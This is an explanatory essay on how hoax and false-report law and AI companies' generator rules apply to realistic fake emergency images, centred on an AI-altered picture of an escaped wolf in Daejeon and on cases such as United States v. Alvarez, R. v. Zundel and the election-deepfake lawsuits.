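# Hoax and False-Report Law and AI Rules on Realistic Fake Emergencies

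## What is a fake emergency image, and what can be done about it?

A fake emergency image is a picture or video of a disaster, crime or danger that did not happen, made to pass for a record of a real event. People have staged and retouched photographs for about as long as photography has existed, but doing it well took skill. Image generators, AI programs that make a picture from a typed description or alter a photograph on request, have made it much easier. A fake picture of a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, stopped trains, and one of a crocodile in Singapore caused similar trouble.

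Two sets of rules apply to fake emergency images. Many countries punish certain false alarms as crimes, and their legislatures and courts decided which ones long before people could make them with computers. AI companies also write rules for their own generators, covering which requests a model should refuse and how to mark what it produces. Both sets of rules came into play during a search for a wolf in South Korea in April 2026.

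### The wolf in Daejeon

On April 8, 2026, a two-year-old male wolf named Neukgu dug his way under the safari fence at O-World, a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. A local elementary school closed. The local government sent hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops to search for him with drones and thermal cameras, according to *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star.

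Within hours, a 40-year-old man had shared a picture of a light-brown wolf trotting through a road junction near the zoo. According to the police account in *Incident 1484*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalog of harms involving AI, he took a photograph of a Daejeon street, used ChatGPT's image tools to add the wolf, and posted the result in a company group chat. The entry relies on a single BBC report. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* reported that it was unclear whether he had also sent the picture to the authorities himself.

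Somebody reported the picture to the searchers anyway, according to Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested*, which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap. The city texted residents a disaster alert warning that the wolf had gone toward the O-World intersection. Officials then used the picture in the city's briefings on the hunt, and the fire department used it in its announcements. Search teams moved from the hills around the zoo to Sajung-dong, a neighborhood in the city's Jung district. Major media also ran the picture, including AFP, which later withdrew it and confirmed through its own analysis that it was fake.

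Searchers caught Neukgu on April 17, after a tip about a sighting in a park. Police identified the man by comparing the picture with security-camera footage from around the zoo, then reviewed his use of AI programs and his upload history. They arrested him on April 23 for obstructing official duties by deception. He admitted it and said he had done it "just for fun." According to PetaPixel, the offense carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, about $6,800. No outlet seems to have reported a trial or a verdict by early December 2026.

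Police told AFP that the picture had delayed the capture "by as many as nine days." That figure is probably too high, even as an upper limit. Neukgu escaped on April 8 and was caught on April 17, so a nine-day delay would mean that searchers would otherwise have caught him on the first day. AFP's report contains no evidence that they were close to doing so, and it describes how he evaded capture despite several sightings. A better measure would be the hours that the teams spent in Sajung-dong before somebody established that the picture was false, plus whatever ground the wolf covered in that time. The press accounts do not give that interval.

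The response cost of a false alarm is the money, staff time and delay to other work that it imposes on those who must answer it. That cost is also harder to work out here because hundreds of people would have been out looking for Neukgu even without the picture. The man can fairly be held responsible only for the part of the search that went to the wrong place and the alert that went to the whole city, and nobody has published a figure for either.

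### What the definition takes in and what it leaves out

The wolf really had escaped, but the scene at the junction did not happen, and the definition concerns only the scene. The same goes for a case that Herald Business reported from Tongyeong, on the south coast, in June 2026. Police there were investigating the murder of a woman in her 60s when photographs of a supposed suspect, a heavyset man in a mask and hat, began to spread on social media. The murder was real, but the man was apparently fabricated, probably with AI or some other editing tool. Commenters were soon guessing from his brow and eyes that he was a Central Asian migrant worker.

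Fakes about a real emergency are arguably worse than pure inventions, because the public is already waiting for news and officials are already looking for leads. An obvious check, such as whether a wolf has in fact escaped in Daejeon, won't expose the fake because the escape is real.

Images of invented events also cause harm. In 2025 a TikTok trend had people use AI to show a homeless stranger inside their house and send the picture to a relative or partner, who then panicked. Such a picture has to fool only one person to cause a false emergency call. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) records false calls in both the United States and Britain. It is a machine-written summary of news coverage with no count of the calls, so it gives little indication of how often they happened.

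The words "could pass for a record" describe the picture, not the maker's motive. A fake wolf picture made for fun can mislead a search team as well as one made out of malice. Motive does matter for two related terms. A hoax is a falsehood presented as fact so that others will believe it and react. A false report is a false claim of a crime or emergency that reaches the police, the fire service or other emergency services, either directly or through someone deceived. A fake emergency image that nobody else has seen is neither. The Daejeon picture became part of a false report, because the searchers received it as a sighting. Whether it began as a hoax depends on what the man told his colleagues in the group chat, if that is where he posted it, and whether they took it for a joke.

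Three other kinds of picture resemble fake emergency images. One is the fictional scene. A still from a disaster film can show a burning school as convincingly as an AI-generated image can, but viewers know it is fiction because they see it in a cinema, with credits, or as part of a game. That context is easily lost, since anyone can post the frame on its own with the words "happening now." An image generator produces only the frame, and the user decides whether to present it as fiction or as a real event.

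An illustration is safer than a realistic image because nobody will send a rescue boat in response to a cartoon or watercolor of a flooded town, even if it is inaccurate or in poor taste. A model completely controls the style of its images, so a company can offer people pictures of a flood that won't pass as evidence of one.

A miscaptioned photograph, such as one of last year's flood presented as this morning's, can misdirect rescuers just as badly as an AI-generated image. Because no generator made it, no generator company could have refused to make it or marked it, and AI-detection software will correctly find no signs of AI. An official who checks only whether an image is AI-generated will therefore miss the deception.

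### The chain of people

Four parties handle a picture like the one from Daejeon before a search team sets out: the company that runs the image generator, the person who makes the picture, the people who share it, and the official who must decide how to respond.

The company acts first and knows the least about what will happen next. Its model can act only between the request and the finished picture. Once the file is on somebody's phone, the model can do nothing more, although the company still has its records and controls the account.

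Criminal law concentrates on the maker of the image, the one person certain to know that the scene is false. But the charge in Daejeon concerned obstructing and deceiving officials. If the man had kept the picture on his own computer, there would have been no obstruction to charge him with. Laws of this kind apply when the falsehood reaches someone and has an effect, or in some places when it is likely to, which is usually well after the picture is made.

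Some people who share a fake emergency image know it is false, while others are deceived by it. Whoever reported the wolf to the search authorities may have been doing what a conscientious resident should. The only arrest mentioned in the reports is the maker's. Yet the sharers did much of the damage, because the picture lost some of its context and gained some authority each time it was passed on. People in a group chat might laugh at the wolf or argue over it, but once it appeared in a city briefing, newsrooms treated it as an official sighting.

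The official is in the hardest position, because ignoring a true sighting of a loose wolf could get someone hurt, while following up a false one wastes hours. Acting on thin evidence is therefore often the right choice, which is why fake emergency images work. Asia Business Daily noted that the Daejeon authorities were still criticized for the time they wasted, and the critics may have had a point. Investigators identified the man by comparing his fake image with security-camera footage from the area. The same comparison on April 8 might have shown that there was no wolf at the junction.

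So the model can intervene before the picture exists, and the courts can act after it has had its effect. In between, while people are sharing it and officials are making up their minds, the company can influence what happens only through whatever it built into the file.

### What a company can do

Companies have seven tools, and they fall naturally into the order in which they operate.

Before generating an image, the model can refuse all or part of the request. That leaves nothing to circulate from this generator, though the user may well go to another one. The model can also alter the request and make something similar, such as the wolf in watercolor, or in a forest instead of at a junction that local people would recognize.

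If the model does make the picture, the company can mark it. Any viewer can read a visible label without a tool, so the man's colleagues and the city's press officers could all have seen one unless somebody had cropped it off. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the pixels that only a detector can find. It helps an official who is already suspicious and knows which detector to use. Provenance metadata, such as Content Credentials under the industry standard C2PA, is signed information attached to the file about how it was made. It can hold much more detail than a watermark, but it is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

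After someone has made a fake image, investigators can request the company's log of who asked for what and when, if it keeps one. In Daejeon, the man's history of using AI programs helped police confirm their suspicion. The company can also close the account of someone who has misused the service, which may prevent another fake image but does nothing about the one already made.

### Judging afterwards and deciding beforehand

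Companies can learn from the long record of hard cases in hoax law, but a court judges a single completed act with evidence, whereas a model receives a request and must apply one rule to everyone who sends it.

If the Daejeon case comes to trial, the judge will have the altered photograph, the camera footage, the man's AI-use history, his confession and presumably some record of where the search teams went and when. The judge can ask what he knew and what he thought would happen, decide whether to believe him, and set the sentence accordingly. On the police's account, the model had only a photograph of a street and a request to add a wolf, though the published reports do not give the wording. The chat group, the text alert and the briefing all came later. If he had been asked at that point why he wanted the image, he could have truthfully given the reason he gave later, "just for fun."

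It was not strange to want a picture of the wolf that month. Neukgu became a national celebrity while he was on the run. President Lee Jae Myung prayed for him in public, and there were meme coins and cake decorations. As an illustration, suppose ten thousand people asked an image generator for a picture of the wolf in a city street, and one of those pictures reached a search team. Refusing every request would prevent one false alarm, if the one man didn't get his picture elsewhere, but would also turn away 9,999 people who wanted a joke or a birthday card. Granting every request would please those people but send the search teams to Sajung-dong. Unlike a judge, the model cannot treat the one man differently unless something in his request sets it apart. Labels and altered requests are appealing largely because they fall between refusing everyone and granting every request.

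A wrongful conviction is grave, but it affects one defendant, who can appeal. A badly written rule in an image generator repeats its error with every user who sends a similar request, and most of them will never learn that the rule exists. However, a court can act only after a hoax, when search teams have already lost hours to it.

This limits which legal tests a company can adapt for its AI rules. A test based on what the defendant knew or intended is hard for a model to use, because most of the evidence appears later or never reaches the model. A test based on what anyone could expect an image to cause is more promising, because most of the information it requires is in the request and that day's news. For example, the request might be for a realistic picture of a dangerous animal at a named junction, and the news might report that the city is searching for one.

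## Which false statements does the law protect?

The charge in Daejeon was obstructing officials by deception. Many legal systems do not make it a crime merely to create a picture of something that did not happen. They punish only certain lies, usually because of the harm they cause. A protected falsehood is a false statement that the state may not punish merely because it is false.

Some governments claim wider powers over false statements. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 makes it an offense to spread certain false statements online, but only if they are likely to harm an interest the Act lists, such as public safety.

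### Why courts tolerate lies

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed the reasons for protecting some false statements in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the case of a man who falsely claimed to hold a military medal. All nine justices accepted that the state must leave some lies unpunished, but they disagreed about how many.

People often get facts wrong in good faith. If a mistake could bring a prosecution, careful people would keep quiet about things they were almost sure of. American courts call this a chilling effect. Courts therefore ask what the speaker knew. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation in the United States has had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The same concern applies in an emergency. Whoever passed the wolf picture to the searchers in Daejeon was probably trying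 to help, and punishing that person would discourage the next witness from reporting a real sighting.

Judges are also wary of letting the state decide what is true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Justice Stephen Breyer imagined a government that prosecutes a pacifist for falsely claiming to be a war hero while ignoring the same lie from other political groups. Justice Samuel Alito dissented and would have upheld the conviction, but he agreed that on subjects such as history and science it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth." Officials can also be wrong about emergencies or have reasons to hide them, even though a question such as whether a bridge has collapsed seems safer to leave to them. In January 2020, police in Wuhan, China, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making false comments after he warned fellow doctors in a group chat about a SARS-like illness,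 which turned out to be Covid-19.

Finally, people can usually correct a lie. Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote that the remedy for false speech is true speech, quoting a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis in support. But Brandeis had limited this remedy to cases where "there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood," and in an emergency there is often no time. AFP later withdrew the wolf picture, but search teams had already spent hours in Sajung-dong.

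### The man with the false medal

In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California, Xavier Alvarez introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor in 1987. Both claims were false, and he had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings. He seems to have wanted respect rather than money or a job, but the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, though the six justices in the majority disagreed about the reason.

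Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four Supreme Court justices, explained that the government may restrict speech because of its content only in a few long-recognized categories, and that falsehood alone is not one of them. The categories include incitement, defamation, fraud, true threats, speech that is part of a crime and, in rare cases, speech that creates a serious and immediate danger that the government can prevent.

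The government answered that it already punished many lies, including lies to federal officials on official business, perjury, and pretending to be a government officer. Kennedy wrote that his opinion did not threaten those laws, because each rested on more than falsity. Perjury, for instance, can lead a court to a wrong judgment. The Stolen Valor Act covered a lie told to anyone, anywhere, even in a whisper at home, and whether or not the liar gained by it. If the government could punish that, Kennedy reasoned, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects, and he cited the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

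He then applied what he called exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the speech directly causes the injury and that no less restrictive measure would prevent it. The government showed neither. It had no evidence that liars like Alvarez lowered the public's opinion of the medals, and a searchable list of recipients would have exposed them. People had realized Alvarez was lying before the FBI began investigating him.

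Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result with a looser test called intermediate scrutiny. It weighs the harm a law does to speech against what the law achieves, and asks whether a narrower law could achieve nearly as much. Breyer thought this test was enough for laws against false statements about easily verifiable facts, but that laws against falsehoods about religion, history or the arts often call for the stricter test. He pointed out that lies can be useful, for example when they comfort the sick or stop a panic.

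Breyer also found that nearly every American law that punishes lies has some limit. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss because of it. He said laws against false reports of crimes and catastrophes either require proof that substantial public harm was directly foreseeable or cover lies very likely to cause such harm, and he cited the federal statute on hoax terrorist attacks and the broadcasting regulator's rule on hoaxes. The Stolen Valor Act had no comparable limit. Congress responded in 2013 with a new Act that requires intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez*.

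Alito, dissenting for three justices, argued that false statements of fact have no value in themselves and that the state should leave some of them alone only to avoid discouraging true speech. He would not protect a lie that does real harm and serves no legitimate interest. He thought the Act could not silence honest people, since people know whether they have won a medal, and Alvarez's own lawyer had conceded the point in court. Alito also doubted that correction would work, because the Defense Department had said it could list only the recipients of certain top honors awarded since 2001. False claims were common. In a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 of the 49 people who identified themselves as Medal of Honor recipients had never received it.

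No opinion won five votes, so lower courts have had to decide which one to follow. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), they look for the narrowest ground that supports the result. That is probably the ground in Breyer's opinion, although judges often quote Kennedy's.

### Nine justices and a loose wolf

If an American had made the wolf picture and sent it to the search team himself, knowing it was false, all nine justices would almost certainly have let the state punish him under a properly drafted law. Kennedy would see a lie to officials about official business that directly diverted the search. Breyer would accept a statute limited to foreseeable public harm. Alito would require only that the lie caused harm and had no good reason behind it.

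The reported facts are harder, because the man posted the picture in a company chat and somebody else may have passed it on. He may never have addressed an official, which weakens Kennedy's comparison with lies to officials, though the government could still point to the misdirected teams. Breyer would ask whether the man could have foreseen that the picture would spread. The dissenters might ask whether he had lied at all. Alito read the Stolen Valor Act as excluding satire, parody and anything else listeners could not reasonably take as a statement of fact, and a wolf picture that the man's colleagues understood as a joke might belong in that category.

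If the picture fooled only the colleagues, Kennedy and Breyer would very likely protect it, and even Alito would have to find some real harm before allowing punishment. Under *Alvarez*, then, an American legislature has plenty of room to punish false alarms but very little to ban the making of fake emergency images. It remains uncertain whether a legislature could restrict a picture that has done no damage yet but could.

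### Fire in a theater

People who want to punish dangerous lies often quote Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in *Schenck v. United States* (1919) that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic." Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had helped send out leaflets urging men to oppose the military draft during the First World War, and the Court unanimously upheld his conviction under the Espionage Act. The government objected that the leaflets would obstruct recruitment, and its case did not depend on whether they were accurate.

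Holmes's line was therefore an illustration, and the Court did not rule on false alarms in *Schenck*. It held that the government could punish words creating a "clear and present danger" of an evil it had a right to prevent. But in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Court limited the punishment of advocacy to speech that is meant to incite imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Kennedy cited the *Brandenburg* rule in *Alvarez*.

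The full line, though, is a fair sketch of a punishable hoax. People who quote it tend to drop "falsely" and "causing a panic," and without those words it would cover someone who shouted after smelling smoke, or who shouted in an empty building. But the line assumes that the shouter is in the room with the people he frightens. Someone who makes a fake picture of a burning school may be far from the parents who see it, and may not have sent it to them.

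### Canada's false news offense

The Canadian law at issue in *R. v. Zundel* (1992) contained the limits that the Stolen Valor Act, the law at issue in *Alvarez*, lacked. Section 181 of the Criminal Code punished anyone who willfully published a statement, tale or news that he knew was false and that caused, or was likely to cause, "injury or mischief to a public interest." Prosecutors used it against Ernst Zundel, who had published a pamphlet suggesting that the Holocaust was a myth. Juries convicted him twice, but four of the seven judges who heard the case in the Supreme Court of Canada held the section unconstitutional.

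The majority objected mainly to the phrase "public interest," which the Code did not define and which they thought "capable of almost infinite extension." Nearly any controversial claim of fact might harm some public interest, so the phrase could expose members of minority groups to prosecution for what they said. The section descended from an old English law against slandering great nobles, and the majority also refused to let the government defend it with a new purpose, fighting racism. They struck the section down even though it applied only to speakers who knew their statements were false.

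The three dissenters thought courts could give "public interest" a definite meaning by tying it to the rights in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They argued that a speaker could be convicted only for knowingly publishing a falsehood likely to do serious injury, and that prosecutions were rare because all this was hard to prove.

Legislators writing a hoax law can learn from *Zundel* to define the harm specifically. "A fire crew went out" is clearer to citizens than "mischief to a public interest." Britain's newer false communications offense is also more definite, because it requires that the sender intend to cause physical or psychological harm to a likely audience. The Canadian majority said it might have accepted criminal penalties limited to situations of serious concern, which would almost certainly include a false report of a collapsed bridge.

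### Election deepfakes in court

American courts have tested laws on AI-made falsehoods mainly in disputes about elections. The best-known dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online, published a mock campaign video, labeled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire." California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two bills in September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by his lawyers.

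One of the two laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue its distributor. The definition covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, which is close to the definition of a fake emergency image. The law applied to false depictions of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances, and to some false depictions of election officials and voting equipment. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prescribed disclaimer. Judge John Mendez called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" when he suspended it in October 2024 (Associated Press, 2024).

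Mendez made his final ruling against the law in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely show someone saying or doing something) threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in acting. But the law punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, while defamation and fraud law deal with harm to a particular person. It also let almost anybody sue, and it punished damaging fakes of a candidate while allowing flattering ones. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video, which Mendez took as evidence that the law was too vague.

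Mendez also suggested that a narrower law might cover false speech that actually causes interference with voters or intimidates them, or lies about plain facts such as the date and place of voting. Both suggestions fit false alarms rather well. Whether a school is on fire is at least as easy to check as the date of an election, and a false alarm that sends out a fire engine has an actual effect.

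Mendez ruled against the compulsory label on satire. California had argued that satirists had nothing to fear because they only had to add a notice. Mendez found that a notice of the required size would fill the whole screen in many videos, and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." Courts in his part of the country apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, when the state compels non-commercial speech, even if the compelled words are true. The state then offered to drop the size requirement, but this did not save the label, because the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive.

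A label spoils a parody because parody works by imitation, but a label on a fake picture of a collapsed bridge is meant to spoil the imitation. A law that required labels on every realistic fake would avoid the charge of singling out satirists, but it would still raise a constitutional question because it would compel speech, and a court would probably examine it strictly.

The order protects only the three named plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical website the Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another online humorist. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their March 2026 brief concerns AB 2655, the companion law that required large platforms to take down deceptive election content. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

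Judges in other states reached similar results in 2026. Hawaii's law punished people who distributed deceptive AI-made election advertisements "in reckless disregard of the risk" of damaging a candidate or changing votes. The Volokh Conspiracy's law blog post *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reprints much of Judge Shanlyn Park's January 30 order striking down the law. Park held that the law fell well outside defamation and fraud because it required only a risk of harm. She also found it too vague, because speakers had to estimate that risk themselves and officials could then second-guess them based on the officials' own politics.

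Montana's law required a disclosure on deepfakes in election material. Its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, defended it, saying it "just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). In September 2026 a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The ruling protects a former legislator and his political committee for this year's election but leaves the law on the books (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

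In February 2026, a federal appeals court left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force during a lawsuit, largely because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). So the decision is weak evidence that such bans are constitutional.

### Is *Alvarez* out of date?

Defenders of these laws think a realistic fake should not be treated like a spoken boast. California argued that election deepfakes are unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* cites the unprecedented speed and scale at which AI can spread falsehoods, and compares a deepfake to forcing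 a person to say or do something on video. Experts for California and Hawaii testified that political deepfakes are "sticky," meaning they stay in people's minds, and that they spread too fast for corrections to catch up.

This argument has some merit. The people who heard Alvarez could judge his credibility, and apparently did. A fake photograph looks like evidence from a camera, so viewers see no speaker to distrust. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy could also point to a list of medal winners that anyone could consult, but there is no similar list for checking whether a bridge has collapsed.

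The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation is also convincing and quick to spread, and that fact-checking by ordinary users reduces its reach. Park and Mendez both found correction a workable alternative. Park also rejected the argument that teaching voters to spot fakes would cost more than a ban, since the state may not restrict speech for the sake of efficiency. This reasoning is sound for an election, where a campaign lasts months and rivals have strong reasons to expose a fake. It is much less convincing for a fake picture of a flood, because rescuers may respond within minutes and someone could die if they wait for a correction.

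Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose work Mendez cited, told The Washington Times (2024) that *Alvarez* did not settle how far the Constitution protects lies, and that "maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake." The law may not need a new exception for false alarms. Breyer had already listed lies about crimes and catastrophes among punishable falsehoods, and his reasoning does not depend on whether the lie is a phone call or a photograph. Supporters of tighter rules need a new exception only if they want to punish people for a realistic fake before it has misled anyone, and the election laws failed on that point.

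### Why a company may refuse anyway

All these limits bind governments: the First Amendment restrains Congress and, through later rulings, the states, and Canada's charter restrains its legislatures and governments. Neither gives a user the right to have a private company draw a picture. OpenAI or Google may refuse to make a fake photograph of Alvarez wearing the Medal of Honor, although the state could not jail him for claiming to have received it. They may also label every image their models produce, although a court might strike down a law requiring the same label. A company's choices about what to publish may count as its own protected speech. The Supreme Court took roughly that view of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but how far it extends to image generators is unsettled.

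In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A regulator who threatened a company until its AI model refused to write any satire of the governor would probably break that rule, even if the company never complained.

An AI company that is free to refuse a request still has to decide when it should, and the courts' reasons for tolerating lies apply to that decision to different degrees. The concern about silencing honest people is weaker, because a refusal imprisons nobody and the user can still say the same thing in words, but filmmakers, teachers and satirists lose pictures they had good reasons to want. The worry about an official arbiter of truth largely disappears, because a generated photograph of a fallen bridge is not a record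 of the event, whether or not the bridge fell. Correction is easier, because the company can attach it to the picture before anyone sees it, while a government has to respond to a picture already in circulation. Mendez's point about jokes still applies whoever imposes the label, so a company that labels every realistic fake will spoil some good jokes.

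## What makes a false alarm a crime?

In a criminal statute, the limits that Breyer looked for in *Alvarez* are elements, the separate facts that a prosecutor must prove. Hoax offenses around the world draw on roughly the same six. Someone conveys a false message, knowing it is false. The message is believable and concerns a subject on which false alarms are dangerous, such as bombs or fires. It reaches a particular audience, which may be the public or only the emergency services. It causes harm, or the sender intends it to.

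Few laws require all six. Legislators tend to trade one for another, so a law about bomb hoaxes may not require proof of harm, while a law about falsehoods in general usually requires some. These choices determine which fake emergency images a law covers, often in ways that have little to do with the size of the emergency response.

### The federal hoax statute in the United States

*False information and hoaxes*, section 1038 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who "engages in any conduct with intent to convey false or misleading information." The conduct can be a phone call, a post or a parcel, and the wording does not exclude pictures. The conduct is an offense only if the information "may reasonably be believed" under the circumstances and indicates that somebody has committed, is committing or will commit one of a list of federal crimes.

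Courts cannot add to the list. It covers the chapters of federal law on aircraft and motor vehicles, biological and chemical weapons, explosives, firearms, shipping and terrorism. It also covers sabotage of nuclear facilities, hijacking, some other crimes aboard aircraft, and damage to pipelines.

Section 1038 lists only crimes, so it leaves out earthquakes, floods, gas leaks, accidental fires and escaped animals. It also omits burglary and ordinary murder. A fake photograph of a highway bridge lying in a river doesn't show why the bridge fell, so section 1038 probably wouldn't cover it, even if it set off a large rescue response. Adding the caption "truck bomb" would bring it under the section. A company that copied the federal test would therefore have trouble applying it to the picture alone.

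The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 20 years if the hoax results in serious bodily injury, and to life if someone dies. The text doesn't require that the sender meant anyone to be hurt for these increases to apply. A convicted defendant must also repay the fire, rescue and other public services that responded.

A separate clause covers false statements about the death, injury, capture or disappearance of an American service member during a war in which the United States is engaged. It carries the same penalties but does not require the statement to be believable. A fake photograph of a captured pilot could fall under it if a court accepted a picture as a "statement."

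### From anthrax letters to section 1038

The law began with the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing the bacteria to news organizations and senators, killing five people. Other people then mailed or left harmless powder. Federal law already covered threats of injury and false claims of a bomb on an airplane. But Representative Lamar Smith told colleagues that someone who left white powder on a computer with a note reading "This is anthrax" violated no federal law, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Anti-Hoax Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001), its report on an early version of the bill. Another member said Norfolk, Virginia, a city of about 275,000, had spent over $70,000 investigating scares. That figure seems to include honest worries as well as hoaxes, since both cost a fire department the same amount.

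In committee, Representative Sheila Jackson Lee proposed requiring prosecutors to prove "malicious" intent, so that the law would spare pranksters. The majority refused because someone who mails powdered sugar has, almost by definition, chosen not to poison anyone, and could always claim it was a joke. The majority thought the law should depend on whether the victims reasonably believed they were in danger. Smith then assured a doubtful colleague, on the record, that nobody would prosecute a prank that was over in a few minutes, but the statute has no such exception.

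The 2001 bill covered only attacks with biological, chemical, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Congress enacted the longer list in December 2004 as part of a law reorganizing the intelligence agencies.

Federal prosecutors use the statute sparingly. TRAC's *False information and hoaxes*, a page of court statistics from a research center at Syracuse University, lists 18 prosecutions and four convictions in the first six months of fiscal year 2026, through March. Those numbers don't give a conviction rate, since some of the convictions probably come from cases filed earlier. The pace of about three new cases a month nationwide roughly matches what the Congressional Budget Office told the committee to expect in 2001, which was a small number of additional cases.

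Recent defendants resemble the ones Congress had in mind. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Clayman, 2026) describes a man who called 911 in 2022, said there was a bomb at the courthouse, and hung up. Police traced him to El Cajon, California, where he had already been convicted over a false bomb report about the same courthouse. He served about 16 months. In Texas, prosecutors used the biological weapons part of the list against a man who claimed on Facebook in April 2020 that he had paid someone to spread the coronavirus in San Antonio grocery stores.

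### Would a reasonable person believe it?

In September 2006, Jake Brahm of Wauwatosa, Wisconsin, posted on the anonymous message board 4chan that trucks would carry seven "dirty" bombs, which scatter radioactive material, to football stadiums in seven cities on October 22. He wrote that the blasts would kill close to 100,000 people. National newspapers reported the threat and noted that officials doubted it. A grand jury indicted Brahm under section 1038 the following February.

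Brahm argued that the jury should consider whether 4chan's readers would have believed him, since he had written for them. In *United States v. Brahm* (Linares, 2007), a New Jersey federal judge rejected this argument when ruling on the motion to dismiss. Federal courts generally take "reasonable" to mean an ordinary sensible person, and the judge saw no reason to read section 1038 differently. Brahm also argued that the law did not warn people that it covered messages not addressed to anyone in authority. The judge answered that Congress had mentioned emergency services only in the part about repayment, and could have required a false report to officials if it had wanted to. Brahm later pleaded guilty and received six months in prison.

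The ruling is bad for anyone who posts a realistic fake to a group that knows it is a joke. Brahm's text sounded implausible, and officials said so, but a photograph of smoke over a real airport terminal has no such obvious sign that it is fake, and a sensible stranger might well believe it.

Linares also worried that section 1038 might punish art, such as a drama in the form of a news bulletin about a terrorist attack, and he accepted that it might reach some works of that kind. He upheld the law partly because realistic false bulletins were rare and hoaxes by attention-seekers were presumably common. He wrote that in 2007, when such a bulletin needed a studio and a cast. Video generators have since made realistic fictional attacks much easier to produce, so a defendant could fairly argue that the law now threatens far more protected speech.

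Marc Keyser wanted publicity for a book about anthrax that he had self-published on CD. In 2007 he sent a Sacramento newspaper a copy and a small spray can labeled "ANTHRAX." Staff evacuated the building, and FBI agents warned him not to do it again. In 2008 he mailed about 120 packages, each with a sugar packet relabeled "Anthrax" in large letters and "Sample" in smaller ones, next to a biohazard symbol. A jury convicted him of hoaxes for three packages sent to a congressman's office, a McDonald's and a Starbucks, and of mailing threats to the two restaurants.

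A hoax can be a federal crime even if nobody believes it. *USA v. Marc Keyser* (Clifton, 2012) upheld all of Keyser's convictions on appeal, including the one for his mailing to a Starbucks manager, who had recognized the packet as sugar and felt no fear for her safety. A McDonald's manager, by contrast, had barricaded his office door. The trial judge had told jurors to decide what a reasonable person could believe, and that the actual recipients might or might not be reasonable.

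Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the sender wanted to be believed, according to lawyer Norton Tooby's summary of the holding in *United States v. Castagana* (2010), another case about fake anthrax letters. The federal offense is therefore broader than the ordinary idea of a hoax, which involves trying to fool people.

Keyser also argued that the First Amendment protected his mailings. The court disagreed, relying on Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez*. It said a false sign of a terrorist attack is more than "a simple lie" because it brings out hazardous materials teams and makes people think they may be dying. But the court vacated his 51-month sentence because the trial judge had increased it for the cost of responding to packages for which the jury had not convicted him.

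### The husband who called 911

State law covers most American false alarms about a local fire or a supposed burglar. In some cases the person who lied never calls the police, as with the fake pictures of homeless intruders that spread in October 2025. According to Police1's *AI homeless man prank* (2025), participants photographed a room at home and inserted a stranger using Google's Gemini, a Snapchat filter or a template in the video editor CapCut. A request as short as "add a picture of a homeless man on my couch" was enough. In Round Rock, Texas, teenagers sent such pictures to their parents, and police received two 911 calls. In Poole, England, a worried parent called 999 after receiving one from a daughter.

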